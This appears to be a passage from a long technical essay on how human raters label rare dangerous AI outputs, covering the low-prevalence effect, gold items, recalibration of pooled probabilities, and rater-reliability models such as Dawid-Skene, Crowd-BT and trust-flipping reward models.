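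A 2024 reanalysis of the same opinions comes closer to answering that. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each of the seven lesion types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. Balanced accuracy was 53.9% for a single opinion, 73.7% for eight pooled opinions, and 78.2% for all the opinions on each image (usually about 24). The crowd's advantage therefore did not come only from common types. Relying on the rater with the best record gave almost the same ordinary accuracy as the whole crowd (78.0%), but a balanced accuracy of only 69.0%. Replacing the crowd with that rater would therefore have missed many of the rarer lesions, with little change in overall accuracy.

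However, more than half of the crowd were medical students, and only about a tenth said they had no medical experience. The app also told them the right answer after three quarters of the images, which was possible because doctors had already established the diagnoses, often by examining tissue under a microscope. A developer could give raters similar feedback on medication doses, but not on novel situations, which would have no established answers.

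Diagnosing written cases is closer to judging a language model. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, pooled the lists of possible diagnoses that doctors and medical students had given for online cases. Groups of two were more accurate than individuals, and accuracy rose up to groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists were also more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. But medical training matters here too, and raters without it may do much worse.

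### What a finer scale adds

So far each rater has mostly chosen one option. Developers often also ask how strongly a rater prefers one of two answers, for example on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025), typical reward-model training keeps only which answer each rater preferred.

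Kagrecha and colleagues asked 39 crowd workers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they were discussing politics at family gatherings. The workers answered on an 11-point scale. The researchers split them into groups of 20 and 19 and used answers from some of the first group to predict the distribution of the second group's answers.

One method, averaging, started with the share of observed raters who had given a score of, say, 0 or below. It moved that share slightly towards the typical share across all questions to predict what share of people would give such a score. The other method used a small neural network that learned from other questions how particular raters' scores related to the second group's answers.

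| Scale | Raters the network needed to match an average of 18 |
|---|---|
| 2 points | About 17 |
| 5 points | About 10 (44% fewer) |
| 11 points | About 8 (54% fewer) |

Averaging treats a −1 and a −5 alike when it estimates the share of scores at or below 0, but the network can use the difference. For instance, if a usually harsh rater gives only a −1, other people will probably be more positive. A two-point scale doesn't provide this extra information. The savings therefore come from a finer scale together with a better way of combining the scores. They do not mean that ten raters on a five-point scale are as good as 18 answering yes or no.

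With measures of error closer to those in reward-model training, the savings shrank to 29% on the five-point scale and 36% on the 11-point scale. Training the network also takes ratings. In an example from Kagrecha and colleagues, averaging 20 ratings for each of 10,000 questions takes 200,000 ratings. The network would need 14 ratings for each question, plus another 20 for each of 1,000 training questions, or 160,000 in total, which reduces the saving to 20%.

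They did not train a reward model, and they derived the two-point and five-point answers from the 11-point ones instead of asking again. Every worker answered every question, whereas each rater in a large project normally sees a small part of the data. The network predicted what a community thinks, so the result is only weak evidence about finding factual errors. Rare cases pose a further problem because the network learns from questions with many ratings. If these are all common cases, it may learn that a rater is generally harsh without learning that this rater's harshest scores identify dangerous doses.

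### When raters can only rule answers out

In some rare cases, no available rater knows the right answer, but several may know that particular answers are wrong. A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a way to use such judgements to measure how often an AI system is right.

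Each question has *K* possible answers, and for each answer there is a specialist. The developer picks one specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's answer is correct. A "yes" identifies the right answer, while a "no" rules one option out. Because the choice of specialist is random, a "no" is equally likely to fall on any of the K − 1 wrong options. Whenever the AI system gives a wrong answer, there is therefore a 1 in K − 1 chance that the specialist has ruled out that very answer. If the system picks a ruled-out option in a share *h* of the cases with a "no", its accuracy is

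A = 1 − (K − 1)h.

On questions with four options, a system that picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70%, and this estimate can be made without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

The method needs a larger sample than ordinary labelling. To match the precision of one ordinary label, the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out options, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the AI system's accuracy. That is almost four with four possible answers and 70% accuracy, but 71 with 16 possible answers and 20% accuracy. The method is therefore least efficient when the AI system does badly on a question with many possible answers, which could easily be the case for a rare disease.

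Yin and colleagues checked the method on questions with known answers. On medical exam questions, a model scored 92.7% on the full answer key. Estimates from 300 ruled-out options also averaged 92.7%, with a typical error of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 300 ordinary labels. They also used such estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But they generated the specialists' answers from the answer keys, so they didn't test how well real specialists rule out options.

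A developer can measure accuracy over many questions with only one rejection per question, but labeling a single case takes enough rejections to leave one option. If a disease must belong to one of five fields and specialists in four of them rule theirs out, the fifth remains. Mistakes accumulate here rather than cancel, because one error is enough to spoil the result. Four independent specialists who are each correct 95% of the time are all correct only 81% of the time. Taking the majority of three specialists in each field would raise that to 97%, but would require twelve specialists instead of four. Elimination also fails if the right answer is missing from the list, as it may well be in a novel situation.

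In an ordinary comparison of two answers, ruling one out is the same as choosing the other, so the method adds nothing. It could help when raters compare many candidate answers and each rater can check for only one kind of fault, such as a wrong dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. Several answers may then remain, or none, because a medical question doesn't have a single correct answer in the way that a case has a single correct diagnosis. The formula for accuracy would no longer apply, but the rejections would still show which answers a reward model should score low.

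## Why raters miss rare cases, and how to correct it

Each rater's miss and false-alarm rates change with how often the target appears, although the calculations so far have treated them as fixed. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early visual search experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the target's prevalence from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%.

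How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A rater who often sees harmful answers may therefore still overlook a dangerous dose if that kind of harm is rare.

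### A threshold that moves with prevalence

Signal detection theory, the standard psychological account of yes-or-no judgements, treats a person's ability to tell targets from other cases as separate from their willingness to say "present". Suppose each answer gives a rater an impression of danger, represented by a number *x*. Among safe answers, *x* follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among dangerous answers, the curve has the same shape but a mean of 1.5. The distance between the two means, d′, measures how well the rater can tell safe answers from dangerous ones. The rater says "dangerous" whenever *x* is above some threshold.

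A threshold of 0.75, halfway between the averages, gives 23% misses and 23% false alarms. Whether that is a good threshold depends on the prevalence, π. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with impression *x* is dangerous are π/(1 − π) × e^(d′x − d′²/2). A rater makes the fewest errors by saying "dangerous" whenever these odds exceed 1, which puts the threshold at

x = d′/2 + ln((1 − π)/π) / d′.

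| Prevalence | Best threshold | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 20% | 1.67 | 57% | 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 2.21 | 76% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 3.81 | 99% | below 0.1% | 1% |

The rater's ability is the same in every row. At 1% prevalence, a rater makes the fewest errors by calling almost nothing dangerous. This is reasonable when both kinds of error are equally bad. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) likewise describes such caution as adaptive in most of life, but perhaps not in medical screening. If missing a dangerous dose is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at 10% prevalence goes back to 0.75.

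*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Low prevalence raised people's threshold for reporting a target by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower. The shift was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices.

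Caruso and colleagues describe a second threshold, for how long people search before they give up. This threshold could matter a great deal when people rate language models' answers, because a rater who expects a long answer to be fine may stop reading before the sentence with the dose.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans and colleagues looked for the effect among specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital, slowly enough that prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where prevalence was 50%.

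The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

A moving threshold probably explains only part of this gap. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the usual formula for ability,

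d′ = z(share of targets found) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. The laboratory figures give a d′ of 1.79. With that ability, a threshold high enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would raise misses from 12% to only 17%. The remaining difference could come from shorter searches, from other differences between a clinic and an experiment, or from chance, since there were only 50 cancers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. They could not have raised prevalence to 50% in a real clinic without the radiologists noticing.

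### How feedback changes the effect

Under some conditions, rarity instead leads people to apply a category more broadly. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to decide whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue, even when the researchers warned them about the change or paid them to be consistent. In another experiment, people judged 240 proposals for scientific studies as if they sat on an ethics board. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

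Feedback seems to be the main reason for the difference. Someone who says "absent" nearly every time, and is told each time that this was right, learns that targets are rare. Without feedback, the same person may start to wonder whether they are being too strict. Lyu and colleagues tested this by asking people to look through images of white blood cells for blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. When prevalence fell from 50% to 20%, the threshold rose if people got feedback after every image, but changed little or not at all if they got none. Both novices and medical professionals showed this pattern, although the professionals' thresholds rose less.

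Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found the same with 803 people who judged photographs of skin lesions on DiagnosUs, a labelling app. The effect also outlasted the feedback. After a set of 80 images with feedback, people were more reluctant to report cancer in the next set if the first had contained few cancers, and more willing if it had contained many. The length of the break between sets, which could be more than a day, made no significant difference.

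People can also learn the prevalence without immediate feedback. The radiologists in the clinic got none, but they knew from experience that cancer was rare.

These results suggest that raters of AI outputs could err in either direction. If they get feedback on gold items that rarely contain a dangerous dose, they will probably miss more dangerous doses. If they judge something vaguer, such as whether an answer is harmful, and get no feedback on their accuracy, they may flag more and more borderline answers. This over-flagging could grow with each round of training, because the model produces fewer clearly harmful answers as it improves.

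### Why a larger crowd may not help

When all raters' thresholds shift in the same direction, so do their errors, and averaging does not remove them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of how this affects pooled labels and the models trained on them.

Their first study reanalysed two experiments in which students classified the same kind of blood cells. The experimenters told the students the share of blasts before each set of images and gave no feedback during the main task. In one experiment, 39 students saw sets with 25%, 50% and 75% blasts. In the other, 57 students began with sets at 50%, then one group moved to sets with 10% blasts and the other to sets with 90%.

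As prevalence fell, individuals missed more blasts and raised fewer false alarms. (One sentence in the paper's introduction says false alarms rose along with misses, which contradicts its results.) Epping and colleagues then drew one, three, five or seven judgements of each image at random and took the majority. In most conditions, larger groups made fewer errors of both kinds. But at 10% prevalence, individuals missed 51.1% of the blasts, and the majority missed more as the group grew. At 90% prevalence, false alarms also increased with group size. The majority-vote formula implies this result when the average rater is wrong more often than right.

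Voting probably did little harm here, because the individual miss rate of 51.1% is close to half. If every rater had missed each blast independently with that probability, a majority of seven would have missed about 52%. The bigger loss is that a developer would have paid for six extra judgements and got nothing for them. At a lower prevalence, individual raters might miss far more than half of the blasts, and a majority vote would then raise the miss rate substantially.

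### Changing the gold items and the question

The second study was a field experiment with 290 participants on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small cash prizes. The app treated two thirds of the images each person saw as having no known answer, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third were gold items. Participants received immediate feedback on these, and their answers determined their place on the leaderboard. Epping and colleagues varied the share of gold items that showed blasts (20% or 50%) and how people answered (yes or no, or a probability on a slider). Each participant took part in one of the four combinations.

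When 20% of the gold items were blasts, individual raters missed roughly 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. The share of blasts among all the images they saw rose only from 20% to 30%, because gold items made up a third of the images.

The balanced gold items may have worked partly because of how raters were scored. In the yes-or-no version, people competed on their accuracy on gold items. If 20% of these are blasts, someone who always answers "no" scores 80%, while a rater with a d′ of 1.5 and a threshold halfway between the two averages finds most of the blasts but scores only 77%. If 50% are blasts, that rater still scores 77%, but always answering "no" scores 50%. The experiment does not separate this incentive from the effect of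 seeing and hearing about more blasts. A developer who ranks or pays raters by their accuracy on gold items at natural prevalence rewards them for missing rare cases.

Asking for probabilities made little difference to how often individuals missed blasts, but when 20% of the gold items were blasts, it greatly reduced how often groups of nine missed them. An average of probabilities can overturn a majority vote, as in the earlier example of three raters with different confidence. The average keeps the doubts of people who lean towards "no", which is useful when a high threshold has turned many of those doubts into misses.

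Epping and colleagues scored the probabilities with a quadratic rule to give people a reason to state their real doubts. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a blast and 0 otherwise. The expected penalty is lowest when people state the probability they believe. For example, someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of a blast can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%.

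### Recalibrating the pooled answer

Probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the event occurs, so that about 30% of the images rated 30% really are blasts. Epping and colleagues corrected poor calibration with the formula

logit f(p) = α logit(p) + β, with logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here *p* is the stated probability and f(p) is the corrected one. A positive β raises all the probabilities, and an α above 1 pushes them further from 0.5. Both α and β are estimated from the gold items, whose answers are known.

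For example, suppose the gold items give α = 2 and β = 2, and nine raters' probabilities for an image average 0.35. The logit of 0.35 is −0.62. Doubling it and adding 2 gives 0.76, which is a probability of 0.68, so the label changes from "no blast" to "blast". An average of 0.10 becomes 0.08, so the label stays "no blast".

Epping and colleagues first applied the formula to each person separately. In the groups with 20% blasts among the gold items, this raised individual misses to about 60% and lowered false alarms to about 3%. Signal detection theory explains why. The original error rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.5, and at 20% prevalence, a rater with that ability who reports accurate probabilities will rarely go above 50%. The table above gives 57% misses and 5% false alarms for such a rater, close to the observed rates. So even when a person's probabilities are well calibrated,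 a developer who cuts them off at 50% can miss most targets.

Averaging nine such probabilities did not solve the problem, and the groups still missed about 55% of the blasts, however many raters they had. The average is too cautious because it doesn't account for several people having found evidence. Suppose 20% of images are blasts and two raters, with independent evidence, each put the chance at 40%. Each has raised the odds from 1:4 to 2:3, a factor of 2.67. Together their evidence raises the odds to 1.78:1, or 64%, but their average remains 40%. Real raters see the same image and their evidence overlaps, so the right correction lies somewhere between plain averaging and treating their evidence as independent. A developer has to estimate it from gold items.

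Roughly three quarters of the images with an uncorrected average between 0.29 and 0.43 were blasts. When Epping and colleagues applied the formula a second time, to the averages, misses fell to about 9% and false alarms were about 3%. Adding raters now also reduced misses.

The second correction, recalibration, keeps the images in the same order, because with a positive α a higher average always becomes a higher corrected probability. Moving the cutoff on the original averages can therefore produce the same error rates. In the example with α = 2 and β = 2, a corrected probability above 0.5 is the same as an average above 0.27. This is the earlier remedy of requiring less than half the votes, with gold items used to set the cutoff. Recalibration also gives a believable probability, which matters if the developer wants to train on soft labels, which keep a proportion such as 0.68 instead of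 rounding it.

Epping and colleagues did not try recalibrating the averages of people's original probabilities, so it is unclear whether recalibrating each person's probabilities first contributed anything. They also did not try a lower cutoff on the yes-or-no votes, which would have been the simplest remedy.

### Classifiers trained on the pooled labels

Better labels matter here only if they produce a better model. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on each of their eight sets of pooled labels, starting with a network already trained to recognise everyday objects. They repeatedly trained on about 80% of the 750 images and tested on the rest, scoring the predictions against the true answers.

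The classifiers mostly repeated the raters' errors. Those trained on labels made when 20% of the gold items were blasts missed more blasts than those trained on labels made when 50% were. Within the 20% group, the classifiers trained on twice-recalibrated labels missed the fewest.

The yes-or-no votes at 20% missed 28% of the blasts, but classifiers trained on those votes missed only 24%. A model can do better than its labels when some errors are inconsistent across similar images, because no general pattern fits them. A reward model might recover from scattered misses in the same way, but it has less chance if raters consistently overlook one kind of dangerous answer.

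In all eight cases, the classifiers were less well calibrated than the labels they were trained on. Epping and colleagues measured calibration by sorting the probabilities into ten bins and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the true share of blasts in each bin. The classifiers trained on the twice-recalibrated labels were still the best calibrated, but a developer who needs accurate probabilities would have to check and correct the model's outputs as well as the labels.

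This is good evidence that the design of a labelling task affects the trained model, but it comes from a single yes-or-no task with small images and established answers. A prevalence of 20% is also far above the rates at which most dangerous answers occur. The training and test images came from the same collection, so the experiment does not cover novel cases. Two of the six authors list an affiliation with Centaur Labs, the company that runs DiagnosUs and sells such labelling, so an independent replication would be useful.

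### Which gold items to use

Epping and colleagues recommend two separate sets of gold items. The first has the natural prevalence of rare cases and measures raters' performance without giving them feedback. The second has a higher share of rare cases and gives feedback to keep raters' thresholds for flagging them low. Wolfe's experiment suggests that the second set could also be used for training before the real work, since its effect carries over to later rating.

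A balanced set is also much cheaper to build. To include 20 dangerous answers at a prevalence of 0.1%, a developer needs 20,000 gold items. A balanced set needs 40. But the recalibration formula will then reflect a prevalence of 50%, and the developer has to correct for this by adding

logit(real prevalence) − logit(prevalence among gold items)

to β. If the real prevalence is 20%, this adds −1.39, and a corrected probability of 0.50 becomes 0.20. At a real prevalence of 0.1%, even a well-founded suspicion can remain far below 0.5, so the cutoff should depend on the cost of a miss. The relevant prevalence is the one in the queue that raters see. If a screening model has already raised the share of dangerous answers to 20%, the correction and the prevalence effect are both smaller.

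The choice of rare cases matters as much as their number. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of images contained one. Adding 50 images that contained a T, with feedback, raised the share of real targets the students found without increasing false alarms. In the next experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra images contained the same letter, the students got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the extra images, which may explain the result.

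By analogy, gold items about overdoses might help raters notice overdoses but not dangerous drug combinations. For a novel situation, there may be no suitable gold items. However, letter searches are very simple, and raters who read for meaning may generalise more.

Results on false alarms differ. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven ways to reduce misses, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if other raters check whatever the first ones flag, since those raters will see a much higher share of real targets.

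### From images to AI outputs

No published experiment appears to have varied prevalence for content moderators or for people who rate language models' answers. The closest experiment is on deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, showed each person 20 political speeches, of which either 20% or 80% were fabricated. The share of fabricated speeches had no statistically significant effect on how well people told them from real ones.

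This result fits the work on feedback, since participants did not learn the right answers during the task and did not know the base rate. They also saw only twenty speeches, which gave them little chance to notice that fabrications are rare, so the result is little evidence about people who rate answers for weeks. Overall accuracy can also stay the same while misses and false alarms change in opposite directions.

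Some evidence suggests that people become less careful after long experience of good outputs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. They often missed defects that caused no visible failure, and were often highly confident when they did. When a test visibly failed, they readily found the fault. In earlier interviews, one user described checking an AI system's work at first, then stopping once it seemed to be doing well. The experiment compared kinds of defect but did not vary how common defects were, so it cannot show how much of this carelessness is due to rarity.

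Applying Epping and colleagues' remedy to a reward model also requires changing the usual question. If raters state the probability that answer A is better than answer B, overlooking dangerous doses produces no general shift towards A or B for the formula to correct, because the order of the answers is normally random and the dangerous one is A as often as B. The raters' bias is towards the more fluent answer, or whatever else they go by when they notice nothing wrong.

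A developer could instead ask about each answer separately, for example "How likely is it that this dose is dangerous?" That question has a rare class, so the developer can use gold items to detect a bias against it and the formula to correct the pooled reply. The developer can then turn the corrected probabilities into preferences between answers.

The correction works only if raters had some suspicion. In one of Epping and colleagues' sets of pooled labels, none of the images with the lowest averages were blasts, so a low enough cutoff separated the missed blasts from the healthy cells. But if nine raters without medical knowledge all put the chance of danger at 2% for both a lethal dose and a harmless one, no cutoff can separate the two answers.

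## Estimating how reliable each rater is

A lower cutoff and a recalibrated average both treat every rater alike. If one of nine raters knows medicine, a developer would rather identify that rater and give their vote more weight. Gold items are the obvious test, but they are hard to make for preference data. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives two reasons why people who compare language models' answers are hard to check: the comparisons lack known answers, and the effect of rating quality on the trained model is unclear. A rater model doesn't need known answers, because it estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of votes.

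### The Dawid-Skene model

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard rater model in 1979. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to comparisons of language models' answers. Each rater *j* has a confusion matrix, a table whose entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that the rater answers *k* when the true label is *t*. For a yes-or-no question about dangerous doses, it might look like this:

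| True label | Rater says "dangerous" | Rater says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 70% | 30% |
| Safe | 5% | 95% |

This rater has a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The model also has a prior, π(t), the share of all cases whose true label is *t*. For a rare class, the prior is its prevalence.

Since nobody knows the true labels, the algorithm alternates between two calculations, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation (EM). It first holds the tables and the prior fixed and computes the probability γ of each possible label for each case *i*:

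γ(i, t) = π(t) × product of C_j(t, vote of rater j on case i) over all raters of case i,

divided by the sum of the same expression over all labels, so that the probabilities add up to 1. It then holds these probabilities fixed and updates the tables and the prior:

C_j(t, k) = (sum of γ(i, t) over cases where rater j answered k) / (sum of γ(i, t) over all cases rater j judged),

π(t) = average of γ(i, t) over all cases.

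Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 of being dangerous, and a rater flagged the first two. The four answers count as 2.0 dangerous ones, of which the rater flagged 1.5, so the estimated catch rate is 75%. They also count as 2.0 safe ones, of which the rater flagged 0.5, so the estimated false-alarm rate is 25%. The new prior probability that an answer is dangerous is 50%. The algorithm uses these estimates to update the four probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Each round fits the votes at least as well as the one before, but the final estimates can still fall short of the best possible fit.

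All the information about reliability comes from how often raters agree. Three raters can produce eight patterns of yes-or-no votes, and the frequencies of seven of them determine the eighth. The model has seven unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates for each rater), so the votes contain just enough information to estimate them. Two raters produce only three independent frequencies for five unknowns, so many different solutions fit the votes equally well.

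### The same votes in two queues

Suppose three raters have the error rates in the table, and two of them call an answer dangerous while the third calls it safe. A "dangerous" vote is 14 times as likely for a dangerous answer as for a safe one (0.70/0.05), and a "safe" vote is 0.316 times as likely (0.30/0.95). If the raters' errors are independent, the three votes multiply the odds of danger by 14 × 14 × 0.316, or about 62.

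At 1% prevalence, the odds that an answer is dangerous rise from 1:99 to 0.63:1, a probability of 0.38. If a screening model has raised the share of dangerous answers in the queue to 30%, the odds rise from 3:7 to 26.5:1, a probability of 0.96.

| Votes for "dangerous" | Probability of danger at 1% prevalence | Probability of danger at 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
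| 2 of 3 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.97 | over 0.99 |

A majority vote would label the answer "dangerous" in both queues, although at 1% prevalence most answers with two "dangerous" votes are safe. As with recalibration, the prior has to match the queue. A developer with a trustworthy screening score for each answer can use that as the prior instead. For example, if the score gives a 10% chance of danger, two "dangerous" votes out of three raise it to 87%. The error rates may also differ between queues, since raters tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

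The model is most useful when raters differ in reliability. Suppose one rater catches 90% of dangerous answers and flags 1% of safe ones, while two others each catch 40% and flag 5%. If only the best rater flags an answer, the three votes multiply the odds of danger by 90 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 36. In the queue where 30% of answers are dangerous, this raises the probability of danger to 94%, even though two of the three raters voted "safe".

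### Two positives in 200 judgements

These calculations assume that the error rates are known. A rater who judges 200 answers at 1% prevalence sees about two dangerous ones, and about 13% of such raters see none. Even if the developer knew which two answers were dangerous, a rater with a true catch rate of 70% would catch both 49% of the time, one 42% of the time and neither 9% of the time, so the measured catch rate would be 100%, 50% or 0%. The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure because it comes from 198 safe answers, which gives a typical error of 1.5 percentage points.

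Measuring a catch rate of 70% with a typical error of five percentage points takes 84 dangerous answers. A rater would have to judge 8,400 answers to see that many if 1% of answers were dangerous, but only 280 if 30% were.

Poor estimates can also make the pooled label wrong. If a rater happens to catch both dangerous answers, their estimated miss rate is zero, and any "safe" vote from them then sets the probability of danger to zero, however the other raters vote. Starting each rater with some imaginary observations, such as seven catches and three misses, prevents this. A rater who catches both real cases then has an estimated catch rate of 9/12, or 75%, and one who misses both has 7/12, or 58%. But these estimates mostly reflect the assumed average, so the model can barely distinguish good raters from bad ones on the rare class.

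Estimating reliability is harder still without gold items. Votes from two raters with the error rates above have a correlation of 0.48 in the 30% queue, but only 0.08 at 1% prevalence. The correlation is lower at 1% because nearly nine in ten flags are false alarms, and under the model's assumptions, raters' false alarms coincide only by chance. Enriching the queue therefore gives raters more rare cases to judge and provides more evidence about how well they judge them.

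### Harder cases and pairwise choices

In 2009, Jacob Whitehill and colleagues added the difficulty of each item to the model. A rater's chance of being right depends on the rater's expertise and the item's difficulty, so a mistake on a hard item counts less against the rater. That is fairer to people who judge many rare inputs. But in this model each item is equally difficult for everyone, while in practice a question about a dose may be easy for a nurse and hard for other raters. The model also has a single level of expertise for each rater instead of separate rates for misses and false alarms, which hides misses when the class is rare.

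Pairwise comparisons need a different formula, because each item has a score instead of a true class. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, describe two. The Crowd-BT model, from 2013, adds a reliability *q* for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = q × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q) × σ(r(B) − r(A)).

A rater with q = 1 follows the usual formula, one with q = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with q = 0 reverses every preference. Shejole and colleagues instead multiply the difference in scores by a competence β between −1 and 1:

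P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

The two formulas predict different error rates when one item is much better than the other. If A is ten points better than B, a Crowd-BT rater with q = 0.9 still chooses B 10% of the time, as a careless person might. Under the other formula, a rater with β = 0.5 chooses B only 0.7% of the time, because errors occur mainly when two items are close in quality. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose fits neither pattern well, because the difference in quality is large but most raters may miss it. If they consistently prefer the dangerous answer, both models will fit the ratings more easily by giving that answer a high score than by treating so many otherwise reliable raters as wrong.

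Shejole and colleagues tested their method on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 raters picked the older of two faces. Its scores put 79.2% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.0% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. On 11,763 comparisons of how hard passages are to read, the results were 69.6% for their method, 68.0% for the ordinary formula and 70.0% for Crowd-BT. The gain on faces may be tiny partly because the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed gold items with large age differences.

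The gains were much larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers who chose at random, always picked the same side, or reversed the right answer. As the share of spammers rose to 44%, the ordinary formula's results fell sharply, while the methods that estimate reliability held up far better. These methods lost some of their advantage when data were sparse, because each rater adds another number to estimate.

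Spammers are relatively easy to detect because they do badly even on common cases. A conscientious rater who overlooks dangerous doses is much harder to detect. The average face rater made 61 comparisons, so if 1% had been rare cases, most raters would have seen one or none. Shejole and colleagues also estimated scores for a fixed set of items, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared.

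### Weighting and reversing votes

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) used a rater model to train reward models for simulated robots. They had every simulated rater judge every comparison, recorded the votes as +1 or −1, and computed the covariance between each pair of raters' votes. The leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives each rater a weight, which is larger for raters whose votes tend to agree with the others'. The pooled label is the sign of the weighted sum of votes. If raters make independent errors, the weights also rank them by accuracy.

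The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority vote in about 90% of random crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most of whom were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. The gain was usually between zero and four percentage points, and it was larger when the raters differed more in accuracy. In a crowd where the gain was about four points, robots trained on weighted labels did better in all three tasks than those trained on majority labels. When the two votes were about equally accurate, the robots performed similarly.

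Chhan and colleagues also simulated a crowd of 15 in which 11 raters wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups. Once the robot could do both, the groups stopped disagreeing and the weights no longer separated them. Raters who differ only in how they judge rare cases would likewise be hard to distinguish using their votes on common ones.

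A rater who is consistently wrong can be as useful as one who is consistently right, if the developer knows to reverse their votes. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) train a reward model together with a trust value for each rater. The trust value multiplies the difference in scores, as β does above. It rises if the rater's votes agree with the current reward model, moves towards zero if they are unrelated to it, and becomes negative, which reverses the votes, if they consistently contradict it.

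When two groups of raters disagree, we can't tell from the votes alone which group is right, because reversing every score and every trust value leaves the predicted votes unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues start the reward model with a score of zero for everything and trust all raters equally, so the first update follows the larger group. The reward model learned the right preferences in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversarial one, but it learned the opposite preferences in every run with one reliable rater and three adversarial ones.

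In a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, two of the three comparison methods had success rates near zero when one of the four raters was adversarial. The new method reached about 85%, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. All the raters were simulated, and each had one fixed tendency. When an adversarial rater reversed only some votes, the method reduced that rater's weight or kept it slightly positive instead of reversing the votes.

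Relying on the majority is especially risky in an enriched queue. If most comparisons contain a dangerous dose and most raters prefer the more fluent, dangerous answer, the few who notice the dose will consistently contradict the majority, and the method could learn to reverse their votes. In a queue of mostly ordinary comparisons, the same raters would usually agree with everyone else and keep a positive trust value, but they would still be outvoted on the dangerous doses.

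### Comparisons that end up as ties

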